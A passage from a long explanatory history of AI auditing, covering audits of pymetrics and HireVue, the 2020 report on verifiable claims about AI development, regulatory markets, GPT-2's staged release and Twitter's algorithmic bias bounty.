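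The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. The code calculated the ratio correctly and kept race and gender out of the training data, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the test by doctoring a client's data. But nothing in the software prevented an employee from putting a model into use without running the test. The company instead relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. Some groups of players had more missing data than others, but filling it in by different methods barely changed the ratios. The auditors could not directly check whether the past players in the bias test resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

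According to the paper, the four pymetrics employees whose co-authorship drew criticism contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The narrow scope seems a more serious limitation. The audit did not cover whether the games measure anything useful, which an employer or applicant could reasonably want to know. Polli told HR Brew that a validation study was under review (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

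A specialist firm carried out later audits of pymetrics under a New York City law. BABL AI (2023) stated that its fee did not affect its decision, and gave an opinion on bias testing and results that the company had presented.

### The HireVue audit

HireVue's software scores recorded video interviews. The privacy group EPIC had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission accusing the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition, as described in EPIC's *In re HireVue*. By December 2019 HireVue was looking for an auditor. It hired ORCAA, the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for a book on the harms of algorithms.

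ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career applicants. It excludes the custom assessments HireVue builds for particular clients to predict results such as sales or job tenure. The auditors read HireVue's documentation and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They did not examine the code or the training data. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue said that it had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affected people. ORCAA's report does not give the fee.

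ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit also prompted HireVue to examine the roughly 5% of videos that its software set aside for a human to score because they contained too little speech. Minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know", so the software set their videos aside more often. HireVue then let the software score short answers too, which closed the gap. It is unclear whether this helped those candidates, because an automatic low score may be worse than being scored by a human. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes it had made.

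News of the audit broke together with news that HireVue was dropping facial analysis, as in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). ORCAA's report shows that the company had begun phasing it out before the audit, so EPIC's complaint and the bad press are more likely causes of the decision.

Most of the criticism was about publicity. ORCAA had written "The assessments work as advertised" in a report about one use case. HireVue (2021) changed this in its press release to "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", which reads like a verdict on all its products. The company replied that the release had specified the scenario. It also told The Markup that the use case was representative, but ORCAA's report says it was "not necessarily common or representative". Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms for bias, said that turning the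 analysis into marketing undermined the whole field. HireVue maintained that it had published the report, while critics complained about the non-disclosure agreement. Both would be right if readers had to accept terms before downloading it.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compared the two audits and much preferred the one of pymetrics, though it faulted the auditors for not disclosing bias statistics for finished models (the published paper does chart them for one model). It argued that under clear professional standards, the HireVue exercise might count as a case study rather than an audit. Brookings also thought it relevant that the more thorough audit was done by academics with other income, and the less thorough one by a firm that depended on client fees. It is plausible that this affected the quality of the audits, but two cases can't establish it. The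 auditors' tasks also differed, since pymetrics had given its auditors a precise claim to test, while ORCAA was mainly trying to find out what worried people.

Both companies volunteered, which is unusual. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost auditing jobs because a client's lawyers feared that an audit would uncover a problem the company couldn't fix and deprive it of "plausible deniability". The companies that do invite auditors may therefore be the ones that expect to pass.

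### Early access and independence

Internal auditors can question the engineers and demand missing records while a design is still easy to change. Their findings can lead a company to abandon a product, as Amazon did with its hiring algorithm. But Amazon did not tell the public, which learned about the problem a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

Raji and colleagues accepted that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warned that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". They argued that internal audits should be only one part of a broader system of checks. Two of Raji's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team. Both had left the company within 13 months of the paper's presentation.

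Gebru left Google first, in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, and that it ignored relevant work on reducing the models' energy use and bias. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and that Google had accepted her resignation when it could not meet them. Gebru said that she had not resigned but had offered to discuss a leaving date after a holiday, and that Google fired her at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter supporting her.

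Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Journalists reported that she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

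Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the dispute was about a research paper rather than a product audit. But in both accounts, Google decided whether its researchers could publish criticism of a technology it was selling, and whether they kept their jobs.

Twitter's ethics team was more open than most. In 2021 it published an audit of the company's image-cropping software, which slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. The team also ran a public contest to find further bias. On 4 November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off about half its staff, including nearly all of this team. Musk said that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day and had no choice. Nobody outside the company had a say in the layoffs, though there is no public evidence that the team's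 findings influenced them.

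## The written proposals, and the move from bias to safety, security and privacy

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which recommended ten mechanisms to help outsiders check AI developers' claims. Outside auditors of facial analysis and hospital software had looked for unequal treatment of different groups. Brundage and colleagues wanted evidence about fairness too, and about whether systems are safe, resist attacks and protect private data.

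### From a workshop on trust to a report on claims

The project began with a white paper on trust in AI development and a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The 35 listed attendees came from universities, industry laboratories and civil society groups. The organisers had invited experts on topics in the white paper, such as secure hardware and third-party auditing, so the eventual list of mechanisms partly reflects who attended.

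Fourteen of the 35 are among the report's 59 authors, who have 30 affiliations between them. Ten authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation and five gave Google. Specialists drafted the parts they knew about, and only the five lead authors vouch for the whole text. Outside reviewers commented on particular parts, but the report as a whole had no formal peer review.

While writing, the lead authors narrowed the subject from trust to verifiable claims because the group lacked the expertise to cover every aspect of trust. A developer could back every claim with good evidence and still build something harmful, so trust also depends on the developer's values, on whether it listens to the people its systems affect, and on what those people can do if something goes wrong.

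Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, that none were trans or non-binary, and that people of colour were under-represented, especially women of colour, many of whom had relevant expertise. The organisers also wished they had included more people with disabilities, more people from low-income communities, and a wider range of countries, politics and religions. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, who had carried out the best-known audits of facial analysis, neither attended the workshop nor co-wrote the report, although it draws on Gebru's and Raji's work on documentation and internal audits.

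### The ten mechanisms

An AI system is software that runs on hardware under the direction of people in some organisation, and the report sorts its mechanisms accordingly.

| Kind | Mechanism | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits | Outsiders cannot see enough of a developer's work to check its claims | A coalition should create a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits |
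| Institutional | Red team exercises | Developers struggle to foresee the flaws an attacker would exploit | Developers should run these exercises and share their methods and tools |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive, and no formal channel, to find and report faults | Developers should pilot bounties |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | A developer that reveals its own failures bears the cost alone | Developers should share more, including through joint channels |
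| Software | Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable logs of their design, development and operation | Standards bodies should develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability | Many systems give no visible reasons for their outputs, and experts disagree about what would count as an explanation | Developers and funders should support research that helps with risk assessment and audits |
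| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Methods exist, but they lack common standards and most developers lack the skills to use them | Developers should build, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Secure enclaves exist on ordinary chips but not on specialised AI chips | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips or agree on best practices |
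| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Developers have no standard way to count compute, so their figures are hard to compare | At least one laboratory should account for a single project's compute in great detail |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Academics lack the computing power to test claims about the largest systems | Governments should substantially increase funding for academic compute |

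Interpretability is research into how a model arrives at its outputs. Privacy-preserving machine learning covers methods for training or running a model without exposing the data.

Many of the recommendations are for cautious steps: a task force, a pilot, more research, or a detailed account of one project. Brundage and colleagues were setting an agenda, and in 2020 several of the mechanisms barely existed for AI.

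The mechanisms are also more useful together than separately. An auditor needs logs, and compute records can reveal work that a developer has not mentioned. Suppose a company has 10 million hours of chip time available in a quarter and reports using 6 million on the project under audit. The auditor would need a reliable count of the total to know to ask about the other 4 million, though the explanation may be ordinary, such as customer traffic or idle chips.

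### Why use a third party?

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since their files contain trade secrets and personal data, and they may hold systems that other people could misuse. But secrecy also helps developers that want to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues proposed giving auditors privileged, secured access to this material, so that they could tell the public whether a developer's claim is accurate without revealing the secrets. Auditors might check how much privacy a product guarantees, how thoroughly the developer tested it for safety, or where its data and labour came from.

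A third-party audit requires the public to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor has better reasons to be honest. Brundage and colleagues hoped that auditors would want to protect their reputations, and that governments and civil society would hold them to account. They also considered licensing auditors, but doubted that one licence could cover a field as varied as AI, and a licence for a single speciality seemed more practical to them.

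They described four forms that auditing could take:

- An independent body audits developers, and the government gives it power to police and punish them.
- Several agencies within a government do the auditing.
- One or more private expert organisations do it.
- The developer audits itself and publishes some of the results.

Self-auditing does not meet the report's definition of a third-party audit. Its inclusion suggests the authors had not decided how much independence to require.

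They also left open whether the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers should pay. A few months later, an audit of pymetrics cost over $100,000 even though it covered only a narrow set of questions. The proposed task force would look into funding, choose the first applications to audit, and find ways to protect intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues saw private audits as an addition to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

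### Claims, arguments and evidence

An auditor with access to records also needs a way to reach a verdict from them. Brundage and colleagues suggested writing an "assurance case" using the Claims, Arguments, and Evidence framework. The writer breaks a broad claim into subclaims and supports each one separately. Anything the writer asserts without support counts as an assumption. In some industries, regulators grant a safety certificate only if they find such a case persuasive.

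One of the report's opening questions comes from a user who wants to translate sensitive documents by machine and needs to know whether the service will keep them private. The report does not work through the answer, but a developer might start by splitting "we keep your documents private" into three subclaims:

- No employee can read a document while the system is translating it.
- The service deletes every document within 24 hours.
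- The developer never trains its models on customers' documents, so their contents cannot turn up in someone else's translation.

The evidence for the claim about employees might be the design of a secure enclave and a signed record of the software running inside it. The argument is that only the approved program can read the enclave's contents. This assumes that nobody has found a way to break in, but researchers have broken into some enclaves.

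To check a company's claim that it deletes customers' documents, the auditor could upload 200 documents under invented customers' names and search the company's storage two days later. If none turn up, that supports the claim, provided the company has shown the auditor all of its storage and did not realise the customers were invented.

The claim about training is the hardest to test. The auditor could plant a made-up nine-digit account number in a document, wait for the next version of the model, and prompt it with the words before the number. A model that had never seen the number would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it, so a correct answer would almost certainly mean the developer's claim was false. A wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that the claim was true, because models do not memorise everything in their training data, and the auditor would then have to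 check the training logs.

If the auditor is 95% confident in each subclaim, and the ways in which the subclaims could be wrong are unrelated, the auditor should be about 86% confident that all three are true (0.95³). A broad claim such as "our system is safe" might need 20 subclaims, which would reduce that confidence to 36%. The auditor also has to check whether the list is complete. For example, none of the three subclaims covers a thief who steals a customer's password. The framework does not set a sufficient level of confidence, but critics can use it to find weak or missing subclaims.

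The example also illustrates one of three limits that Brundage and colleagues conceded, the gap between narrow claims and broad ones. The second is that nobody may bother to check a claim. Many people say they value privacy but choose products for convenience or brand loyalty, and the authors did not think consumers should have to do the checking anyway. The third is that the people harmed by a false claim may lack the political power to make a developer stop. Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation would have to limit some uses of AI and compel developers to provide evidence on important claims.

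### Aviation and accounting as models

Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel. They wrote that passengers board a plane because technologies, norms, laws and institutions support airline safety, not because they believe the manufacturer's publicity. The comparison followed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the report acknowledges in a footnote that even the airline safety system needs constant vigilance.

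Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, looked more closely at what had gone wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking. Under an older arrangement, the company paid these employees, but they reported directly to the FAA. Later, the FAA let an organisation inside the company choose the staff, and the company managed them. In 2015, government investigators found that one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 such staff had reviewed the work of nine in a year. According to press reports, people at Boeing had noticed problems with the 737 MAX's software, but their managers discouraged them from reporting the problems.

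Flying has nevertheless become extremely safe, so the FAA's system must have got a lot right. But the comparison supports independent checks backed by a well-staffed regulator more than it supports checks that companies arrange themselves. Failures are also easier to detect in aviation, because everyone notices a crash, while a translation service could leak documents for years without its customers finding out.

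Brundage and colleagues' other main comparison was with financial accounting, where companies prefer auditors with a good reputation. But reputation is an imperfect safeguard. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms until the collapse of its client Enron in 2001 destroyed it. Accountants can also check a company's books against detailed rules shared across the profession. Brundage and colleagues admitted that AI auditors had no established techniques or best practices.

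Credit ratings are a more worrying precedent from finance. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and similar agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Clark and Hadfield recounted that investors paid for the ratings at first, but in the 1970s the agencies switched to charging the borrowers. Meanwhile, US regulators wrote the ratings of approved agencies into more and more financial rules, so many borrowers needed a good rating whether or not it was useful to investors. Enron had high ratings right up to its bankruptcy. In 2008, whole classes of mortgage-based securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight.

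Concern for their reputations did less to keep credit rating agencies careful than one might expect. Clark and Hadfield cited research finding that Standard & Poor's, after errors damaged its reputation, recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Borrowers paid for the ratings and liked high ones. A 2006 law gave the US financial regulator more power over the agencies but expressly barred it from regulating their methods. An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor is in much the same position as those borrowers, unless someone else oversees the auditor.

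### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield designed their own scheme with these failures in mind. In a regulatory market, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Every carmaker must hire one, but can choose which and can switch. The regulators work out how to meet the target, perhaps by analysing data from the cars to spot dangerous behaviour. The government checks whether the cars under each regulator meet the target, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

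The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, while the government's target stops them from competing on leniency. Clark and Hadfield imagined an independent company checking the 737 MAX for the FAA. The company's target might have included ensuring that typical pilots could learn to fly the plane within a day of study.

The case for private regulators was that governments lack the money and the engineers to keep up with AI. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Engineers who worked on safety inside a laboratory could leave to found a private regulator. The government could then concentrate on overseeing perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

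Clark and Hadfield saw all the features of their proposal in the regulation of legal services in England and Wales, where a government-appointed board approves and oversees the bodies that license lawyers. An international scheme for medical devices had many of the same features. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States agreed to accept a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private auditor, and officials watch some of the auditors at work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Companies evidently preferred one audit to several, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge how well the scheme worked.

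A regulatory market needs enough customers. Clark and Hadfield pointed out that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, it is hard to keep several regulators in business. A regulator with one or two clients also risks losing much of its income if it upsets them. This is a serious problem for the most advanced systems, which few companies can afford to build. The government also needs a result it can measure, such as the number of car accidents each month, because it cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a regulator was doing its job.

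Researchers were still developing the idea in 2023. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) kept the same basic design and described private regulators as translating the government's goals into technical requirements. *Both eyes open* (2023) modelled the incentives of private regulators and AI companies mathematically, assuming for simplicity that a single government could make every company work with a regulator before deploying advanced AI. That assumption is reasonable for studying incentives, but the rating agencies and Boeing got into trouble largely because governments did not use their power or had too little.

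### Why rivals might accept checks

A developer may refuse an audit if it expects its competitors to cut corners and get ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party expects to gain by not doing so. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

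They noted that buyers usually push companies to make safe products, but buyers of AI can rarely judge how safe a system is and may not be the people it harms. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants rather than the court that bought it. Drug companies also gain by being first, yet they do not usually compete by cutting safety, most likely because regulation and lawsuits make unsafe drugs expensive for them. AI companies faced much weaker regulatory and legal pressure in 2019.

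The paper presents the problem as a simple game. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, two companies each choose whether to take care or cut corners. The table shows the first company's payoff.

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 8 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 10 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability the company assigns to its rival taking care. Taking care is then worth 8*p* on average, and cutting corners is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 7*p* + 3. Since *p* cannot be more than 1, cutting corners is always worth more, even if the company is certain its rival will take care. If both companies reason this way, each gets 3 instead of the 8 it would get if both took care.

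Suppose audits let customers see which company is cutting corners, and some customers leave, so the payoff of 10 falls to 6. Cutting corners is then worth 3*p* + 3, and taking care has the higher payoff when *p* is above 0.6. An audit that raises a company's confidence in its rival from 50% to 70% would now lead it to take care instead of cutting corners.

Askell and colleagues listed five things that encourage cooperation. This example includes two of them, more trust in the other side and a smaller reward for cheating. The others are a larger gain when everyone takes care, a smaller loss for a careful company whose rival cheats, and a worse outcome when everyone cuts corners. An audit without consequences can only affect trust, which would not have been enough with the original payoffs. In practice, companies deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate if they catch a rival cheating,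 so information is worth more than in the one-off game.

Askell and colleagues did not claim that AI companies were already in such a race. Their argument only works if being first brings a real advantage, and they acknowledged that latecomers often do better by learning from the leader. They also simplified by treating care as all or nothing, although companies can invest more or less in safety and may disagree about what they promised.

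Their examples of self-regulation support the same conclusion as the Boeing case. The US nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme. One possible reason is that the inspection body has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose real penalties.

### A shorter list in 2021

Twelve of the 59 authors returned to the subject in *Science* in December 2021 with *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). They kept the seven institutional and software mechanisms and left out the three hardware ones. They were also firmer about what audits need. Auditors should have strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns, and a company that fails an audit should face meaningful consequences. By then they could cite a proposed European Union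 law that included third-party auditors, audit trails and the sharing of incidents.

Avin and colleagues singled out a proposal for independent audits that Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues had published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* earlier that year. Independent assessors would examine a system's risks in advance, the developer would keep standardised audit trails, and independent auditors would check whether it had followed the relevant guidelines and regulations. The proposal is closer to a working procedure than the 2020 report's proposal for a task force, although someone would still have to write the standards for each kind of system.

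### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

Most audits until then had examined products that outsiders could use. The literature review *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) covered audits of Google's search engine, Spotify-style recommendations, Amazon's Rekognition, and services such as Uber and TaskRabbit. Many of these audits concerned harm to individuals or groups, which auditors could study by submitting queries or photographs and recording the results. They could not use this method on a system that its developer had not yet released.

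OpenAI faced that situation in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

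During those nine months, OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger models. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described partnerships with four institutions:

- Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's fake news.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it.
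- The University of Oregon tested it for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its output.

The Cornell researchers had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs, as a propagandist might, and asked people whether they were credible. People found the second-smallest model's text credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the largest model was only slightly better than the next largest, mainly in its best outputs.

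Researchers at Middlebury trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it soon produced text consistent with each ideology. OpenAI also watched online forums and found some talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

This was an early case of a laboratory letting outsiders test a model before release, but it was not an independent audit. OpenAI chose the partners, negotiated the terms and decided what to do with the findings, and researchers from Cornell and Middlebury co-authored its report. OpenAI also had limited control over the technology, as other researchers replicated GPT-2 while it held back the largest model. One group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

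The study also shows how much harder misuse is to measure than unequal error rates. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy on a test set in which half the texts came from GPT-2. If only one in 100 posts on a website came from the model, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds of text, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. Only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. The detector's usefulness therefore depends on how common machine-written posts are, which nobody knew.

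### Does the system work at all?

Some fairness researchers also broadened their work to ask whether AI systems function at all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that AI systems in use often do not work, and that academics, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. Debates about whether a system is ethical tend to assume that it does its job. The group used case studies to classify how systems fail, and argued that attention to functionality helps people see policy responses they often overlook. The authors included a legal scholar and a member of the American Civil Liberties Union.

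A hiring program that picked applicants by lottery, for example, would select every group at about the same rate. With enough applicants it would easily pass the four-fifths rule, but it would be useless. The audit of pymetrics left out job performance, so it could not have shown an employer whether the product was better than a lottery.

Raji and colleagues worried about systems that do less than their sellers promise, and OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would write convincing propaganda. Both concerns raise questions that a comparison between demographic groups cannot answer. For example, a faulty medical device can injure patients of every race equally often, and a leak can expose every customer's documents.

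### What each group wanted to check

| Text | Who wrote it | What to check | Main harm in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* (2018) | Two fairness researchers | Error rates by skin type and gender | Products that fail darker-skinned women |
| Askell and colleagues (2019) | Three authors at OpenAI | Whether companies keep to norms on safety | Unsafe systems built in a race |
| Solaiman and colleagues (2019) | OpenAI staff and academic partners | Misuse, detectability and bias of one model | Disinformation, spam and extremist propaganda |
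| *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) | Mostly Google employees | Whether a product fits the company's own principles | Harm from products that nobody examined before launch |
| Clark and Hadfield (2020) | An OpenAI policy researcher and a legal scholar | Results set by government, such as accident rates | Misuse, and AI that pursues the wrong goals |
| Brundage and colleagues (2020) | 59 authors from laboratories, universities and think tanks | Claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy | Accidents, attacks, privacy violations and bias |
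| Avin and colleagues (2021) | Twelve of those 59 | Much the same, at or close to deployment | Robot accidents, bad decisions in medicine and courts, surveillance, manipulation and warfare |
| Raji and colleagues (2022) | Fairness, legal and civil liberties researchers | Whether a system works | Reliance on products that do not do their job |

Researchers' work on bias and safety overlapped. OpenAI's staff were writing about misuse and development races before Google's employees proposed their internal audits. Brundage and colleagues combined the two lines of work by applying methods that fairness researchers had developed, such as model cards and internal audits, to concerns about safety and security. They noted that developers had so far paid more attention to documenting their models' biases than their safety.

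Including safety, security and privacy let auditors ask about a developer's conduct and unreleased systems, as well as the outputs of products on sale. It also gave more people a reason to want audits. A security engineer or a rival laboratory might have little interest in a gender classifier's error rates, but would care a lot about whether a company protects its models from theft.

The move away from bias left auditors without an easy comparison. *Gender Shades* could show, without anyone having to decide what error rate was acceptable, that a classifier did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Safety, security and privacy have no such comparison group, so someone has to set a standard first.

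Differential privacy, a privacy technique, adds controlled statistical noise so that people who see a study's results cannot easily tell whether a particular person's data went into it. This guarantee is precise, and an expert can check it. But Brundage and colleagues warned that non-experts may understand privacy differently. If a study finds that almost everyone in a village has a certain illness, a villager who refused to take part still loses some privacy, which differential privacy does not prevent.

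Claims about security go out of date because attackers respond to defences. Brundage and colleagues considered methods for protecting AI systems against inputs designed to fool them, and found only one that had withstood several years of attempts to break it. If an auditor reports that a system resisted every known attack, that result covers only the attacks known at the time.

Testing for rare accidents takes far more trials than the 1,270 photographs Buolamwini and Gebru needed for their audit of bias. By the rule of three, an auditor who wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses needs about 3 million representative trials without a failure.

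## Trials of bounties, red teams and incident sharing

An auditor who cannot run 3 million random trials can instead ask people to deliberately look for failures. Software companies have long done this with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and with red teams, which attack a company's systems at its request. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to try both, and to tell others about failures that had already happened.

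### The idea of a bias bounty

Rubinovitz (2018), in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, argued that nobody gained much when the press exposed a biased product, because the company got some bad publicity and the people affected got at best an apology and perhaps a fix. Large companies already paid for reports of security flaws, so Rubinovitz suggested that they pay for reports of bias too. An average company on HackerOne, a bounty platform, was then paying $100 to $1,000 per flaw, and Google paid out $3 million in 2016.

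Rubinovitz expected many false reports, and some reluctance to hire staff to sort through them, but thought this was fair to ask of companies whose business is sorting content. A weaker point in the proposal was that it let each company define bias according to its own values, so a company could choose a narrow definition and pay for very few reports.

Rubinovitz was later one of the co-authors of the 2020 report, in which Brundage and colleagues listed six things a developer would have to work out:

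- how much to pay for problems of different severity
- how to invite and judge entries
- when to make the problems public
- how people using a product can report problems with it
- how to handle reports and release repairs
- how to avoid perverse incentives, such as drawing skilled people into badly specified problems

Experience with security flaws is only a partial guide to handling flaws in AI systems. For example, a developer may have no ready fix for a biased model. Brundage and colleagues thought paying for a report of the bias could still be worthwhile, because users benefit from knowing about the problem. Unlike security researchers, AI researchers also had no settled custom for how long to wait before publishing a flaw.

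### Twitter's contest

Twitter was the first company to try a bias bounty. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter's photo previews favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests, and the posts spread widely, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

Twitter's cropping tool predicted how strongly each point on a grid over a photograph would draw people's gaze, then cropped around the highest-scoring point. Its engineers had trained it on recordings of eye movements. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), three Twitter employees tested it on portraits of celebrities placed side by side, using 10,000 random pairs for each combination of groups. It chose the white woman in 63.5% of pairs that matched a white woman with a Black man, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.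 The effect on the site could be larger, because the tool would choose the same face every time someone posted a given picture, even if that face scored only slightly higher, and people share some pictures thousands of times.

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter drop the tool and give users more control. In May 2021 the company stopped cropping photographs of standard proportions in its mobile app.

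Two months later, Twitter opened the same tool to the public for a week. It gave entrants the model and the code that turned the model's scores into a crop, and asked them to look for harms that its own study had missed (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter by submitting working code, an explanation of the harm and a proposed score for their entry.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how the scoring worked. An entry earned points for the type of harm, with more for denigrating, stereotyping or under-representing people than for economic or psychological harm. Harms from ordinary photographs earned more than harms that required doctored images. The judges then multiplied the points by ratings for factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the argument.

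The multiplier for the number of people affected was controversial. As an invented example, suppose two entries each earn 20 points, one for a harm to millions of people and the other for a harm to thousands. If the multipliers are 1.5 and 1, the entries score 30 and 20, even if each person in the smaller group suffers just as much. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, who is trans, told Tech Brew that such a rule discourages people from looking for harms to trans users. Costanza-Chock liked the extra points for harms that cut across more than one marginalised group.

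Twitter received about 30 entries, most of them in the last few hours, and its staff had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before the judges met. The four judges included Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security, and Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, who had co-written the 2020 report.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize. Kulynych generated artificial faces and altered them, keeping other features much the same, to see which changes raised the tool's score. Lighter skin raised the score in 37% of cases, a more stereotypically feminine face in about 25% and a younger one in 18%, according to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*.

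It is hard to know what these percentages mean for real photographs, because Kulynych scored faces one at a time. When Yee and colleagues scored their celebrity portraits one at a time, the tool's preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that the tool responded to contrast, so a face's score might depend on the rest of the picture. Kulynych admitted that a week had not left enough time for rigour. In The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), he argued that the short deadline was a good thing, because a company could hear about a possible harm early instead of waiting years for proof.

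The other four prizes totalled $3,500, half of the $7,000 awarded. HALT AI, a company, found that the tool sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad found that it favoured Latin over Arabic script, and Vincenzo di Cicco that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. An anonymous entrant showed how users could avoid the cropping. In its own study, Twitter had concentrated on Black and white men and women and had not looked for several of these problems.

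The contest's effect on the product is much less clear. Twitter had begun to retire the tool before the contest started, and a spokesperson told ZDNet that the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product", in a report that Hi-Network republished. The company said it would apply what it learned to its internal work. The contest therefore tried out ways to price and judge reports of bias, but barely tested whether a company would fix what outsiders found.

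Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but called the cropping tool "relatively unimportant", since Twitter kept the software that ranked posts and targeted advertisements closed. He also pointed out that about 25 entrants had worked unpaid. Both complaints seem fair, though a company is probably most willing to try something new when the risk is low.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme. But the company laid off nearly all of the team in November 2022, and Kucenko and colleagues found no further public bias bounties at Twitter.

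### The Algorithmic Justice League's advice

The Algorithmic Justice League published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* in January 2022. Its five authors, including Raji and Buolamwini, interviewed people who ran security bounties, reviewed the literature and studied how companies had handled past reports of flaws (AIhub, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?*, 2022). Twitter's contest was their case study.

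The League found that companies were already extending bounties beyond security, but with little planning and no established best practices. Google and Facebook paid for reports of misused data, and Rockstar Games paid for evidence that its software wrongly flagged players as cheats. A company also needs staff who can assess reports of harm and act on them, which the League called a "digestive system"; otherwise, most of the reports will go unread.

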